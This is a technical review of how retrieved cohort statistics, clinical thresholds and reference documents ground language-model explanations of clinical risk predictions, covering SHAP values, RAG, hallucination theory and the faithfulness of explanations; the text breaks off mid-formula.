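# Grounding language-model explanations in population statistics and reference documents

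## How an explanation is grounded in retrieved material

A clinical prediction model, or predictor, uses a patient's hospital records to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the patient will die in intensive care or return to the emergency department within a month. Many accurate predictors give no reasons that a person could follow, so developers ask a language model, a system trained to produce text, to write the reasons in ordinary prose, called a narrative explanation. A language model that writes freely may invent a figure or a cause. The common remedy is to ground the text in retrieved material. Software fetches relevant information, such as average values for comparable patients or the cut-off for an abnormal blood test, and adds it to the language model's prompt with an instruction to write from it. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

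*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates whether an adult who came to an emergency department with a mental health condition will return within 30 days. In one example, the patient had made four visits in two months, while the cohort, the group whose records the researchers analyzed, averaged 1.03. Of the cohort, 26.60% returned within 30 days. The predictor puts this patient at high risk, mainly because of the visits. Suppose that a fast heart rate, which also counted in the study's high-risk case, raises the estimate a little further. A clinician who sees only the words "high risk" cannot judge whether the estimate makes sense, so the language model has to supply a few sentences that help.

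### SHAP values

Before anyone can explain the prediction in words, something has to establish which inputs mattered. The usual tool is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a result from game theory about how to divide a payoff fairly among players. A SHAP value is the amount by which one input moved a prediction above or below the predictor's average output. The values add up:

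f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

Here x is all of the patient's inputs, and f(x) is the predictor's output for that patient. The base value φ₀ is the output one would expect without knowing anything about the patient, in practice the average output over some reference group. Each φᵢ is the SHAP value of one input, positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it, and Σ denotes the sum over all inputs.

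The size of a push can depend on what one already knows, so SHAP averages over every order in which the inputs could become known. Invented numbers show the procedure. Let the base value be 0.27 and this patient's output 0.62, with visits and heart rate as the only inputs. If one learns the visit count first, the expected output rises from 0.27 to 0.47, and the heart rate then takes it to 0.62. In the opposite order the heart rate takes it from 0.27 to 0.32 and the visits take it the rest of the way. The visits contribute 0.20 in one order and 0.30 in the other, so their SHAP value is 0.25. The heart rate contributes 0.15 and 0.05, which gives 0.10. Together with the base value, that makes 0.62 again. For any number of inputs M the same average is

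φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For a linear predictor with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the formula for an input's SHAP value simplifies to the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. With a weight of 0.05 per visit, four visits against an average of 1.03 would yield 0.05 × 2.97, or about 0.15. This is partly why it seems natural to pair a SHAP value with a cohort average. The two are much less closely related for the tree-based predictors common in medicine. Another limit is that SHAP values depend on the choice of reference group. Sarpong and Commey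 (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that SHAP values do not measure what would happen if someone changed the input.

### Why builders turned to prose, and then to sources

Software usually draws SHAP values as a bar plot with the largest contribution at the top, and the bars point right for inputs that raised the risk and left for those that lowered it. SHAP dominates the field that Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, but they suggest that a short summary in words may suit a busy anesthesiologist better than a plot that informs a researcher. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) go further in *NEURON*, calling such plots static and hard for clinicians to interpret. That difficulty is one reason they built their system, which explains predicted deaths among patients with acute heart failure.

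Interviews with clinicians support a milder version of that complaint. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed a SHAP plot and two other kinds of explanation to 15 German professionals who treat heart patients. Several found the axis labels and units unclear, and one cardiologist did not know what a SHAP value was. After a brief explanation, most found the plot intuitive, and 12 of the 15 ranked it first. Everyone received a short introduction, so the study does not test whether clinicians can read the plot unaided. Some still wanted something the plot lacked. One heart failure nurse would have considered it complete with normal ranges. The nurse wanted context more than prose, and retrieval can supply that context.

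The other motive is that a language model can misread bare SHAP output. When Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) gave such output to ChatGPT in *ContextualSHAP*, the summaries were often inaccurate or misleading. One recurring error was confusing E[f(X)], the average prediction, with f(x), the prediction for the person at hand. In the example above, that would mean telling the clinician that the patient's risk is 27% when the predicted risk is 62%. Dwiyanti and colleagues responded with a tool that adds definitions of the symbols, plain names for the inputs and a description of the predictor's purpose. These additions help the language model interpret the numbers but supply no facts about other patients or about medicine, so any such facts in the text still come from the language model's training.

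Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, instructed language models to briefly suggest why each input might have mattered. These suggestions draw on the models' general knowledge, whereas earlier work only summarized the SHAP table. The suggestions make the text more persuasive whether or not they are right.

### Retrieval step by step

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave RAG its name, and the system it describes is still a good guide to the steps. Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The developer first chooses a corpus, the body of text that the system may consult. Lewis and colleagues used Wikipedia as of December 2018. Software then splits the corpus into short passages, in their case 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder converts each passage into an embedding,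 a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for passages of similar meaning. Software then stores the embeddings in an index built for fast search.

When a question arrives, an encoder converts it into numbers of the same kind, called the query. The system scores each passage by how well its numbers match the query's and keeps the best few. Lewis and colleagues kept five or ten during training. The system then joins these passages to the original question, and the language model generates its answer from the combined text. For the emergency patient, a developer might build the query from the inputs with the largest SHAP values, so that the system searches for passages on frequent emergency visits and rapid heart rate.

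In early experiments, human raters compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by a language model with retrieval and the other by a similar model without it. They judged the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%. But retrieval did not confine the model to its sources. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, because the language model could draw on its training. This ability is useful in a quiz, but in a clinical explanation it lets a model fill a gap with a statement that nobody can trace to a source, and on these figures most such statements would be wrong.

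Papers on clinical explanation use the word "retrieval" for at least three different operations:

- A search over documents works as just described. It can reach a very large body of text, and it can also return a passage that resembles the query without answering it.
- A query to a statistics database asks for a defined quantity, such as the return rate among patients with four or more recent visits. The answer is an exact count, provided that the query names the right column and the right reference class, meaning the group of people with whom the individual is compared.
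- A fixed table goes into every prompt unchanged. No search can fail, since there is none, but the table holds only what its maker thought to include, and a mistake in it reaches every patient's explanation.

NEURON mixes these methods. It searches an index of text derived from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical concepts, and looks up each patient's notes by hospital-stay identifier. A hand-made table of thresholds covers all 18 clinical inputs. Ahmed and colleagues use "document retrieval" for something simpler, a structured prompt that combines cohort figures, ranked SHAP values, the cut-offs between risk levels and the patient's own data. A low error rate from a prompt that always contains the right table is weak evidence about the accuracy of a system that must first find the right page among thousands.

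All these methods depend on coverage, the share of needed facts that the retrieved material contains. A language model can copy the average number of visits from its prompt if the figure is there. But if the prompt lacks the return rate for patients with a fast heart rate, the model must leave that rate out or make it up.

### Three kinds of material

Cohort statistics are averages, frequencies and outcome rates computed over a defined group of people. An explanation can use them to compare the patient with others, for example by stating that the patient had four visits against an average of 1.03, or currently uses tobacco in a cohort where 35.52% of people smoke or otherwise use tobacco. The statistics describe the hospital's own patients, who may be very unlike the general public.

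A clinical threshold is a published cut-off or range that marks a measurement as normal or abnormal. An explanation can use one to justify words such as "high," "low" or "severe." The NEURON table, for instance, lists thresholds of 30 breaths per minute for respiratory rate and 91% or below for blood oxygen saturation, and cites a paper for each.

Whether a reading counts as elevated can depend on whether it is compared with an average or a threshold. In the heart failure data behind NEURON, the lowest reading of blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly) averaged 36.47 mg/dL, while the threshold in the table is 43. A reading of 40 is elevated relative to the cohort's average but not relative to the threshold, so a sentence that calls it "elevated" without naming the standard leaves the reader to guess.

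Reference documents are guidelines, textbooks, research articles and entries in medical vocabularies. They are meant to support statements about what a finding means or what a clinician might do about it, which a table of averages cannot support. Documents also need the most interpretation of the three kinds of material, because a guideline rarely covers a patient's exact combination of findings.

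### Five kinds of sentence

A short explanation for the emergency patient, composed here for illustration, might run as follows.

> The patient visited the emergency department four times in the past two months, compared with a cohort average of 1.03 visits. The number of visits raised the predicted risk more than any other input. The patient relies on emergency care far more than most of the cohort. Repeated visits suggest that outpatient treatment is failing, and an early follow-up appointment would make a return less likely.

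The sentences read as one smooth argument, yet each rests on something different.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | What could bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Four visits in two months | Copied patient fact | The patient's record |
| Average of 1.03 visits | Copied population figure | The cohort statistics |
| Visits raised the predicted risk most | Attribution to the predictor | The SHAP values |
| Relies on emergency care far more than most | Inferred claim | A correct comparison of retrieved figures |
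| Outpatient treatment is failing; follow-up would help | Medical or causal claim | Clinical evidence from outside the predictor |

A program can check the copied facts and figures by matching numbers, and it can check the attribution against the ranked list of SHAP values. It is harder to check an inferred claim, which is a comparison or conclusion that the language model draws from retrieved figures instead of copying. Here both inputs are correct, but the conclusion goes beyond them because an average alone does not show what most patients do. The last sentence is an unsupported claim, meaning that none of the patient's data, the predictor's output or the retrieved material supports it. It may be medically sound, but a SHAP value for the visit count does not support it, because that value describes the predictor and not what would happen to the patient after a follow-up appointment.

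Real explanations mix these kinds more closely. The example sentence from Ahmed and colleagues gives the patient's number of visits, the cohort average, the judgment that the patient is "substantially above" it, and the claim that visits are the main contributor. "Substantially" is an inference, but the copied numbers on either side make it seem as well supported as they are. A sample from NEURON moves from raised blood urea nitrogen and low urine output to cardiorenal syndrome, a condition in which heart and kidneys fail together, and then attributes low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. A threshold can establish that a value is abnormal, but the diagnosis needs support from clinical notes or medical reasoning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that their language model added outside information that nothing in its input could justify, despite explicit rules and five sources of evidence.

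Automatic checks tend to sort claims into categories that are easy to tell apart. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model to extract each input's rank, direction of effect and value from each narrative, along with any "assumption," their term for general knowledge that can't be checked against the SHAP table. Their scheme has no category for comparisons with the average, although the prompt contained averages and their sample narrative, about a football match, describes a team's eight attempts at goal as relatively low compared with the average. Such a check can leave inferred claims of this kind untested.

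### Source support, truth and model faithfulness

An explanation can be right or wrong in three separate ways. It has source support if it agrees with the material the language model was given, it is true if it agrees with the world, and it has model faithfulness if it matches what drove the prediction. If the cohort table contains an outdated return rate and the language model copies it exactly, the sentence has source support but is false. If the language model recalls a correct medical fact that no source contains, the sentence is true but lacks source support.

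The literature uses "faithfulness" for more than one of these ideas. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) uses it for how closely an answer sticks to the retrieved sources, and lists correctness separately. In research on explaining predictors, the term more often means agreement with the predictor's inner workings. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measure agreement with the SHAP table in the prompt, and they acknowledge that this captures faithfulness to the predictor only if the SHAP table is itself faithful. Readers therefore can't learn much from a high "faithfulness" score unless they know which comparison produced it.

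One of their experiments shows how the three ideas differ. The researchers reversed the direction of every effect and the order of importance in the SHAP tables, then gave the tables to four language models. An altered table might show that scoring goals lowers a team's chance of supplying the man of the match. Text that followed the altered tables would almost never have agreed with the original directions, but between 15% and 31% of the stated directions did, depending on the language model. The researchers suspect that the language models replaced implausible entries with relationships learned in training. The resulting text made better sense but had less support from the tables it was meant to explain. In this experiment, the replacements happened to match what the predictor had done. If a predictor had learned a strange relationship from bad data, the same kind of replacement would have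 hidden the fault from the person best placed to notice it.

Adding medical material can also make an explanation reflect the predictor less closely. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining predicted deaths in intensive care. One used a single prompt, and the other ran the same small language model through four steps, including one that applied clinical guidelines. On the 14 cases they could compare, the average score for use of guidelines rose from 0.143 with the single prompt to 0.762 with the four steps. But overlap with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP values fell from 0.171 to 0.077, on a scale where 1 means the explanation named exactly those three.

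The rise is large enough to be credible despite the very small sample. The fall is less certain, since the confidence intervals overlap (0.075 to 0.279 for the single prompt, 0.018 to 0.143 for the four steps). Both overlap scores are low because each design gave the language model only the patient's data and the predicted probability, not the SHAP values. The model had to infer which factors had driven the prediction, and with guidelines its inferences shifted toward factors that matter in medicine. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a usable system may need a check against the SHAP values in addition to the guidelines.

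## Theory: what retrieved material can and cannot guarantee

Language models sometimes fabricate claims because they must recall a figure that appeared rarely or never in their training data. Retrieval removes this well-understood cause, but others remain, and most of them concern what the model concludes from a correct figure.

### Why a model without sources invents facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that it cannot be inferred from other facts about the person. If the date was not in its training data, a model can only guess. A hospital's cohort statistics are arbitrary in much the same way. Nothing about emergency medicine implies that the patients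 studied by Ahmed and colleagues averaged 1.03 recent visits rather than 1.3.

The mathematical argument links writing to judging. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones in this way will also produce false ones when it writes:

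err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is its error rate on the is-it-valid test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a calibration error. It is the difference between the total frequency with which the model produces statements it rates above the threshold and their total frequency in the training data. Pretraining, the initial training to predict text, tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

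To estimate how many facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of training examples that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next example will be one that has never occurred. They call this share the singleton rate, sr, and prove that with N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, there are 364 wrong dates per person and N is a billion (an invented figure), the two middle terms come to about 0.005 each. The model must then get at least 19% of birthdays wrong, less whatever δ allows.

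*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. This suggests that retrieval should help most with rarely stated facts, such as the return rate at one hospital, which may appear in a single article or nowhere. It should help less with the common cut-offs for a fast heart rate, which textbooks and websites repeat.

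However, repetition does not guarantee accurate recall. Language models have often fabricated references to publications, even though publications are mentioned in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the models' design may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

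In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) identify limited memory as another reason. They imagine a model that has seen every true fact and may treat everything else as false, so that nothing is left to guess. It still has to tell facts from plausible falsehoods with a limited number of bits. If it accepts every true fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the falsehoods, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. At 6.6 bits per fact, ε is 1%, and the model would still accept three or four of the 364 wrong birthdays for each person. Each further tenfold cut in ε requires another 3.3 bits per fact. The theorem strictly applies only when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, so the birthday arithmetic is a rough illustration. Under the usual training loss, the best use of limited memory is to be confident about all the facts and equally confident about some falsehoods.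 Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers.

A finished product can still avoid inventing answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only from a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know," never invents anything. Later stages of training could teach a language model similar restraint, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points, and admitting ignorance would score higher.

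In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard under such scoring. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on 4,326 factual questions fell from 71% to 61%, while wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The same could happen with clinical explanations if developers score them on completeness, because an explanation that admits a gap in the retrieved material would then score lower than one that fills the gap with an invented figure that nobody checks.

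### What changes when the fact is in the prompt

Suppose the prompt now states the cohort's average number of visits. The bound on arbitrary facts no longer applies, because it assumes that the right answer is random given the prompt. The model now only has to copy the answer, and copying is a regular pattern that it can learn from almost any text. Guo and Li make a similar point about memory, which is no longer the limit when the fact is stored outside the model.

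But removing one cause of error does not guarantee accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," the question contained everything needed for the answer, yet in ten trials the model wrongly answered 2 or 3. They also warn that a model with search is still rewarded for guessing whenever the search fails.

A fact also has to reach the prompt. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) writes RAG as the probability of retrieving a passage times the probability of generating the answer given that passage. For a claim in an explanation, it helps to split the product further. In the table, each probability assumes that all the conditions above it hold, and all the numbers are invented.

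| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is in the corpus | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The system retrieves it | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The language model uses it | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| The language model copies it correctly | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Any inference from it is valid | 0.90 | 0.58 |

A copied figure needs only the first four conditions, so its chance of reaching the answer intact is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.64. Perfect copying would raise this only to 0.65. Improving retrieval from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise it to 0.72, and putting a fixed table in every prompt, which needs no search, would raise it to 0.80. Real rates differ between systems, and expert audits in medicine have measured some of them.

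If the chain breaks, the language model may leave the figure out or supply one from training that happens to be right, so the remaining 0.36 is not a rate of false statements. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "grounding violation" for any answer without support from the knowledge base, true or false. Accuracy tests cannot detect the true ones, so the paper proposes asking questions whose answers are known to be missing from the knowledge base. Any answer to such a question counts as a violation.

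*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for embeddings of any fixed length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no query can return together as the top results. In the simplest case, each embedding is a single number, and a document's score is its number times the query's. A positive query ranks documents from the highest number to the lowest, and a negative query reverses the order. With three documents, then, no query can return the highest and lowest without the middle one. Longer embeddings allow far more combinations, but no fixed length allows every combination in every collection. An explanation for an unusual patient may need a rare combination that the retriever can't return, perhaps a passage on frequent emergency visits and another on a fast heart rate. The theorem does not identify which types of combination will fail,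 and it does not apply to a database query or a fixed table.

A language model can answer from memory even when a retrieved fact in its prompt contradicts what it remembers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 language models prompts that contradicted facts from their training. Larger models tended to favor the remembered answer, as did models asked about better-known subjects, but results varied widely between model families, and rewording the question could change the outcome substantially. A local average that the model has never seen doesn't conflict with anything it remembers, but a hospital's own cut-off may conflict with the textbook value. The kind of fact that a model recalls best unaided may therefore also be the hardest to correct through the prompt.

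### True figures, false explanation

The last condition in the table can fail when every other one holds. Consider an invented predictor whose only input is heart rate. It outputs a risk of 0.20 for anyone below 100 beats per minute and 0.40 for anyone at 100 or above. In the cohort, 15% of patients are at 100 or above, so the average output is

0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.23

The mean heart rate is 85, and this patient's is 95. The predictor gives the patient 0.20, which is below its average output of 0.23. Heart rate is the only input, so its SHAP value is the whole difference, 0.20 − 0.23 = −0.03, which means it lowered the prediction. A language model that receives the two heart rates could easily report both correctly and still write that the patient's above-average heart rate raised the predicted risk.

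The error comes from assuming that risk rises steadily with the input. In a linear predictor with a positive weight and independent inputs, an above-average value always has a positive SHAP value, so the inference would be correct. This predictor has a step, and the patient's heart rate is below it. More inputs would not make the sentence correct. If their effects simply added to that of heart rate, heart rate's SHAP value would still be −0.03.

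A clinical threshold of 100 would have led to a better sentence, but only because the predictor's step is also at 100. If the predictor had learned a step at 90 instead, the same patient would receive 0.40, which is above the average, and the heart rate would have raised the prediction despite being normal by the published standard. Neither an average nor a clinical threshold shows where a predictor's steps are. Controlled experiments have measured how often language models make inference errors, but the example doesn't depend on that rate, and a perfect retrieval system would have supplied all of its figures.

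### Which group does the patient belong to?

Inferences about the patient, rather than the predictor, face an older problem, which is that each person belongs to countless groups with different outcome rates. In the cohort of Ahmed and colleagues, 26.60% of patients returned within 30 days. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rate was 55% among those with four or more recent visits, 35% among those who also had a regular psychiatrist, and 50% among those who were over 60 as well. The same patient could belong to all four groups, and each rate would be correct but give a different estimate of that patient's risk.

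Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It used to count mainly against the view that a probability is a frequency within a group, since that view gives no single answer for an individual. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects versions of the other main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency. According to Hájek, the theories that avoid it do so by leaving unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek's answer is that probability is always relative to a condition, so the patient has no unconditional probability. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which of the many conditional probabilities should guide a decision about the patient.

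The same dispute has arisen in the philosophy of medicine. One proposal is that doctors could avoid the reference class problem by treating an individual's probability as a degree of belief rather than a tendency within the patient. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) replies that a doctor still has to decide which facts should shape that belief, and that choosing the reference class is part of that decision.

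Narrow groups are small, so the natural response of using the narrowest one available can give a very uncertain rate. If the over-60s in the example number 12, and six of them returned, the rate is 50% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 79%. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can minimize the problem of choosing a group across many predictions made together, but cannot solve it for any one person. This helps a hospital that wants good decisions on average more than it helps a clinician reading one explanation, in which the language model or its developer has chosen the group without saying so.

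Even when people agree on which group to compare a patient with, the group's return rate does not determine that patient's risk. A rate of 40% could mean that everyone in the group has a 40% chance of returning, or that half have a 70% chance and half have a 10% chance. In the second case, "this patient has a 40% chance of returning" is wrong for every patient in the group, given what could be known about them. The rate supports the statement that 40% of patients in the group returned. That statement is longer and less direct, so a language model asked for fluent prose could easily shorten it to the claim about the individual.

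### From association to cause

Readers of an explanation often want to know what to do, but a true comparison can suggest the wrong action. Suppose we have 200 invented patients, half with severe illness and half with mild illness, and we count how many returned among those who had a follow-up appointment and among those who did not.

| Illness | Returned, with follow-up | Returned, without follow-up |
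|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All patients | 34 of 100 (34%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Patients with follow-up appointments returned less often at each level of illness but more often overall, because doctors gave most of the appointments to the severely ill. Someone who retrieves only the bottom row, which shows the overall rates, might conclude that appointments increase returns. Retrieving the figures by severity would correct this mistake, but it would not establish that appointments prevent returns, because the two groups could differ in other ways, such as whether the patients had stable housing. However large the cohort table, a causal claim needs a randomized trial or a study design that makes a convincing case that nothing else explains the difference.

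### Source support is not model faithfulness

All these errors can occur with good sources. Better evidence about patients would prevent some of them, but it would not reveal what the predictor did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. The paper gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from written explanations to justify another model's decisions, with no guarantee of faithfulness. A language model that explains a risk score from cohort tables and guidelines is much like this generator. The sources make its text more plausible, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They describe a judge who mistakes such an explanation of a defendant's risk of reoffending for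 the model's actual reasoning.

They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor does it prove faithfulness if users make good decisions with the explanation. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights never reflect the model's reasoning. By this argument, a panel of clinicians who approve an explanation can confirm that its medical content is sound, but not that it accurately describes how the predictor works.

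In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formally define an explanation as "trivial" if every predictor that could have produced the given output for the patient would also have received the same explanation. Any explanation that depends only on the patient and the population is trivial, so a cohort comparison on its own, however accurate, carries no information about the predictor. For example, a comparison of a patient's heart rate of 95 with an average of 85 would read the same if the predictor ignored heart rate.

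SHAP values do depend on the predictor, which is why developers add them to the prompt, but they carry less information than their wording suggests. In the step example, a patient with a heart rate of 130 has a SHAP value of 0.40 − 0.23 = +0.17, yet a drop to 105 would not change the predicted risk. The patient at 95 has a SHAP value of −0.03, yet a rise of five beats would double the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general. Its theorem covers SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up in the same way as SHAP's, and when the effects of the inputs are additive, each input's contribution must be the same as if that input were considered alone.

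Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any contribution such a method might assign and any behavior near the patient's value, some sufficiently flexible predictor has both. The prediction may therefore rise, fall or stay flat as an input with a positive SHAP value increases, and someone who knows only the SHAP value is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The theorem covers continuous inputs and flexible predictors such as neural networks, but not linear predictors. Because the worst case might be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing there too, both at finding which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether an input mattered locally.

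SHAP values can even mislead about which inputs mattered. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes predictors for which exactly computed SHAP values give no importance to inputs that influence the prediction and some importance to inputs that do not. An invented predictor with two yes-or-no inputs, recent surgery and fever, shows how this can happen. All four combinations of these inputs are equally common.

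| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Recent surgery | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No recent surgery | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The patient has had surgery and has a fever, and the output is 0.50, compared with an average of 0.45. Learning about the surgery first raises the expected output by 0.05, and learning about the fever then adds nothing. Learning about the fever first raises the expected output by 0.10, and learning about the surgery then lowers it by 0.05. Averaged over both orders, the contributions are 0 for surgery and +0.05 for fever. A narrative faithful to these values would attribute the raised risk entirely to fever. Yet removing the fever would leave this patient's prediction at 0.50, while removing the surgery would change it to 0.60.

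*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends such cases to predictors with continuous inputs and outputs. These constructed examples do not show how often clinical predictors behave this way. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Informative here means that the values reduce the complexity of the set of predictors that remain possible. A hospital that knows its predictor is simple can therefore learn more from a SHAP value than one that knows nothing about the predictor's form.

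### When the language model is also the predictor

Some systems have no separate predictor and ask one language model to estimate the risk and give its reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such a model cannot simply report why it answered as it did, because language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. Asking for an explanation may also change the prediction, and the same model can give different answers and different reasons when run twice on the same input, which undermines some of the usual tests of faithfulness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changes in wording shifted what models reported about their own state, although the state stayed the same.

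Other results are more favorable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped other language models predict that model's behavior. The explanations corrected between 11.0% and 36.5% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong, so they contain information about how the model decides, but most of the wrong predictions remained uncorrected. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found that training can improve faithfulness, with some signs that the gain carries over to new tasks. They built their training examples with a feature attribution method, so any errors in that method would carry over into the training target.

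Whether larger models explain themselves better depends on the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits to the input that would reverse their own predictions, and larger models' edits worked more often, with a correlation of 0.87. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested a different ability, found steady improvement with size in one family of models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through indirect tests like these, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. It regards how to validate such tests as an open problem.

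When a model cites a retrieved guideline, the guideline may have influenced its estimate, or the model may only have added it to the explanation afterward. One can test this by removing the passage and running the model again several times. If the estimates stay the same, the guideline probably had little influence on them. This is a version of the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, and it requires access to the system, not just its output.

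### The case for staying close to the SHAP values

A defender of SHAP could accept most of these objections and still argue that an explanation confined to SHAP output can at least be checked against it. In the heart-rate example, a program could compare the word "raised" with the value −0.03 and reject the sentence. Despite their doubts about SHAP, Günther and colleagues similarly say that explanations in general should ideally come with some means to verify or contest them.

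The reply is sound, but the same check would also approve the sentence that blames the fever. An explanation that kept strictly to SHAP values would also have to omit the normal ranges that the heart failure nurse interviewed by Haas and colleagues wanted to see. A developer can include both SHAP values and normal ranges by putting them in separate sentences. One sentence would state that heart rate lowered the prediction by 0.03, and another that the patient's heart rate was 95 against a cohort average of 85, with no "because" between them.

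For questions about what the predictor would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of running it again with changed inputs. For the patient with a heart rate of 95, this would show an output of 0.20 at every heart rate below 100 and 0.40 at 100 or above. Software could put these results in the prompt alongside the cohort statistics, and a program could check any sentence about them. Like SHAP values, the results would describe only the predictor, not how a drug that slowed the heart would affect the patient.

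## Controlled experiments: population figures with and without a data source

If language models mostly invent the facts that few texts state, they should do poorly on the rates and averages of particular groups of people. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, give the example of a 45-year-old woman who is always tired and asks a language model how likely she is to have diabetes. She tells it that her body mass index is 29 and that she does not smoke. A good answer starts from the diabetes rate among similar people. Unless someone puts that rate in the prompt, the model has to supply it from its training.

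### What language models know unaided

Plečko and colleagues compared models' answers with ten US datasets, including the census bureau's yearly household survey, three health surveys, a survey of drug use and the FBI's arrest statistics. In 75 of the 169 tasks they built from these datasets, the model has to say how one characteristic varies with another, such as diabetes with age. The other 94 tasks concern a yes-or-no outcome in groups defined by two to five characteristics, such as depression by age, sex and income.

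The researchers gave the models the tasks in two forms. In the first, they asked a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", offered "yes" and "no" as lettered answers, and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. A model that gave 0.01 to "yes" and 0.03 to "no" counted as estimating 25%. In the second, they asked for the probability directly and offered 0%, 100% and twenty bands of five percentage points in between. The second form is closer to a narrative explanation, where the model has to state a rate.

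The score for a task is

S = 100 × max(1 − D_model / D_baseline, 0)

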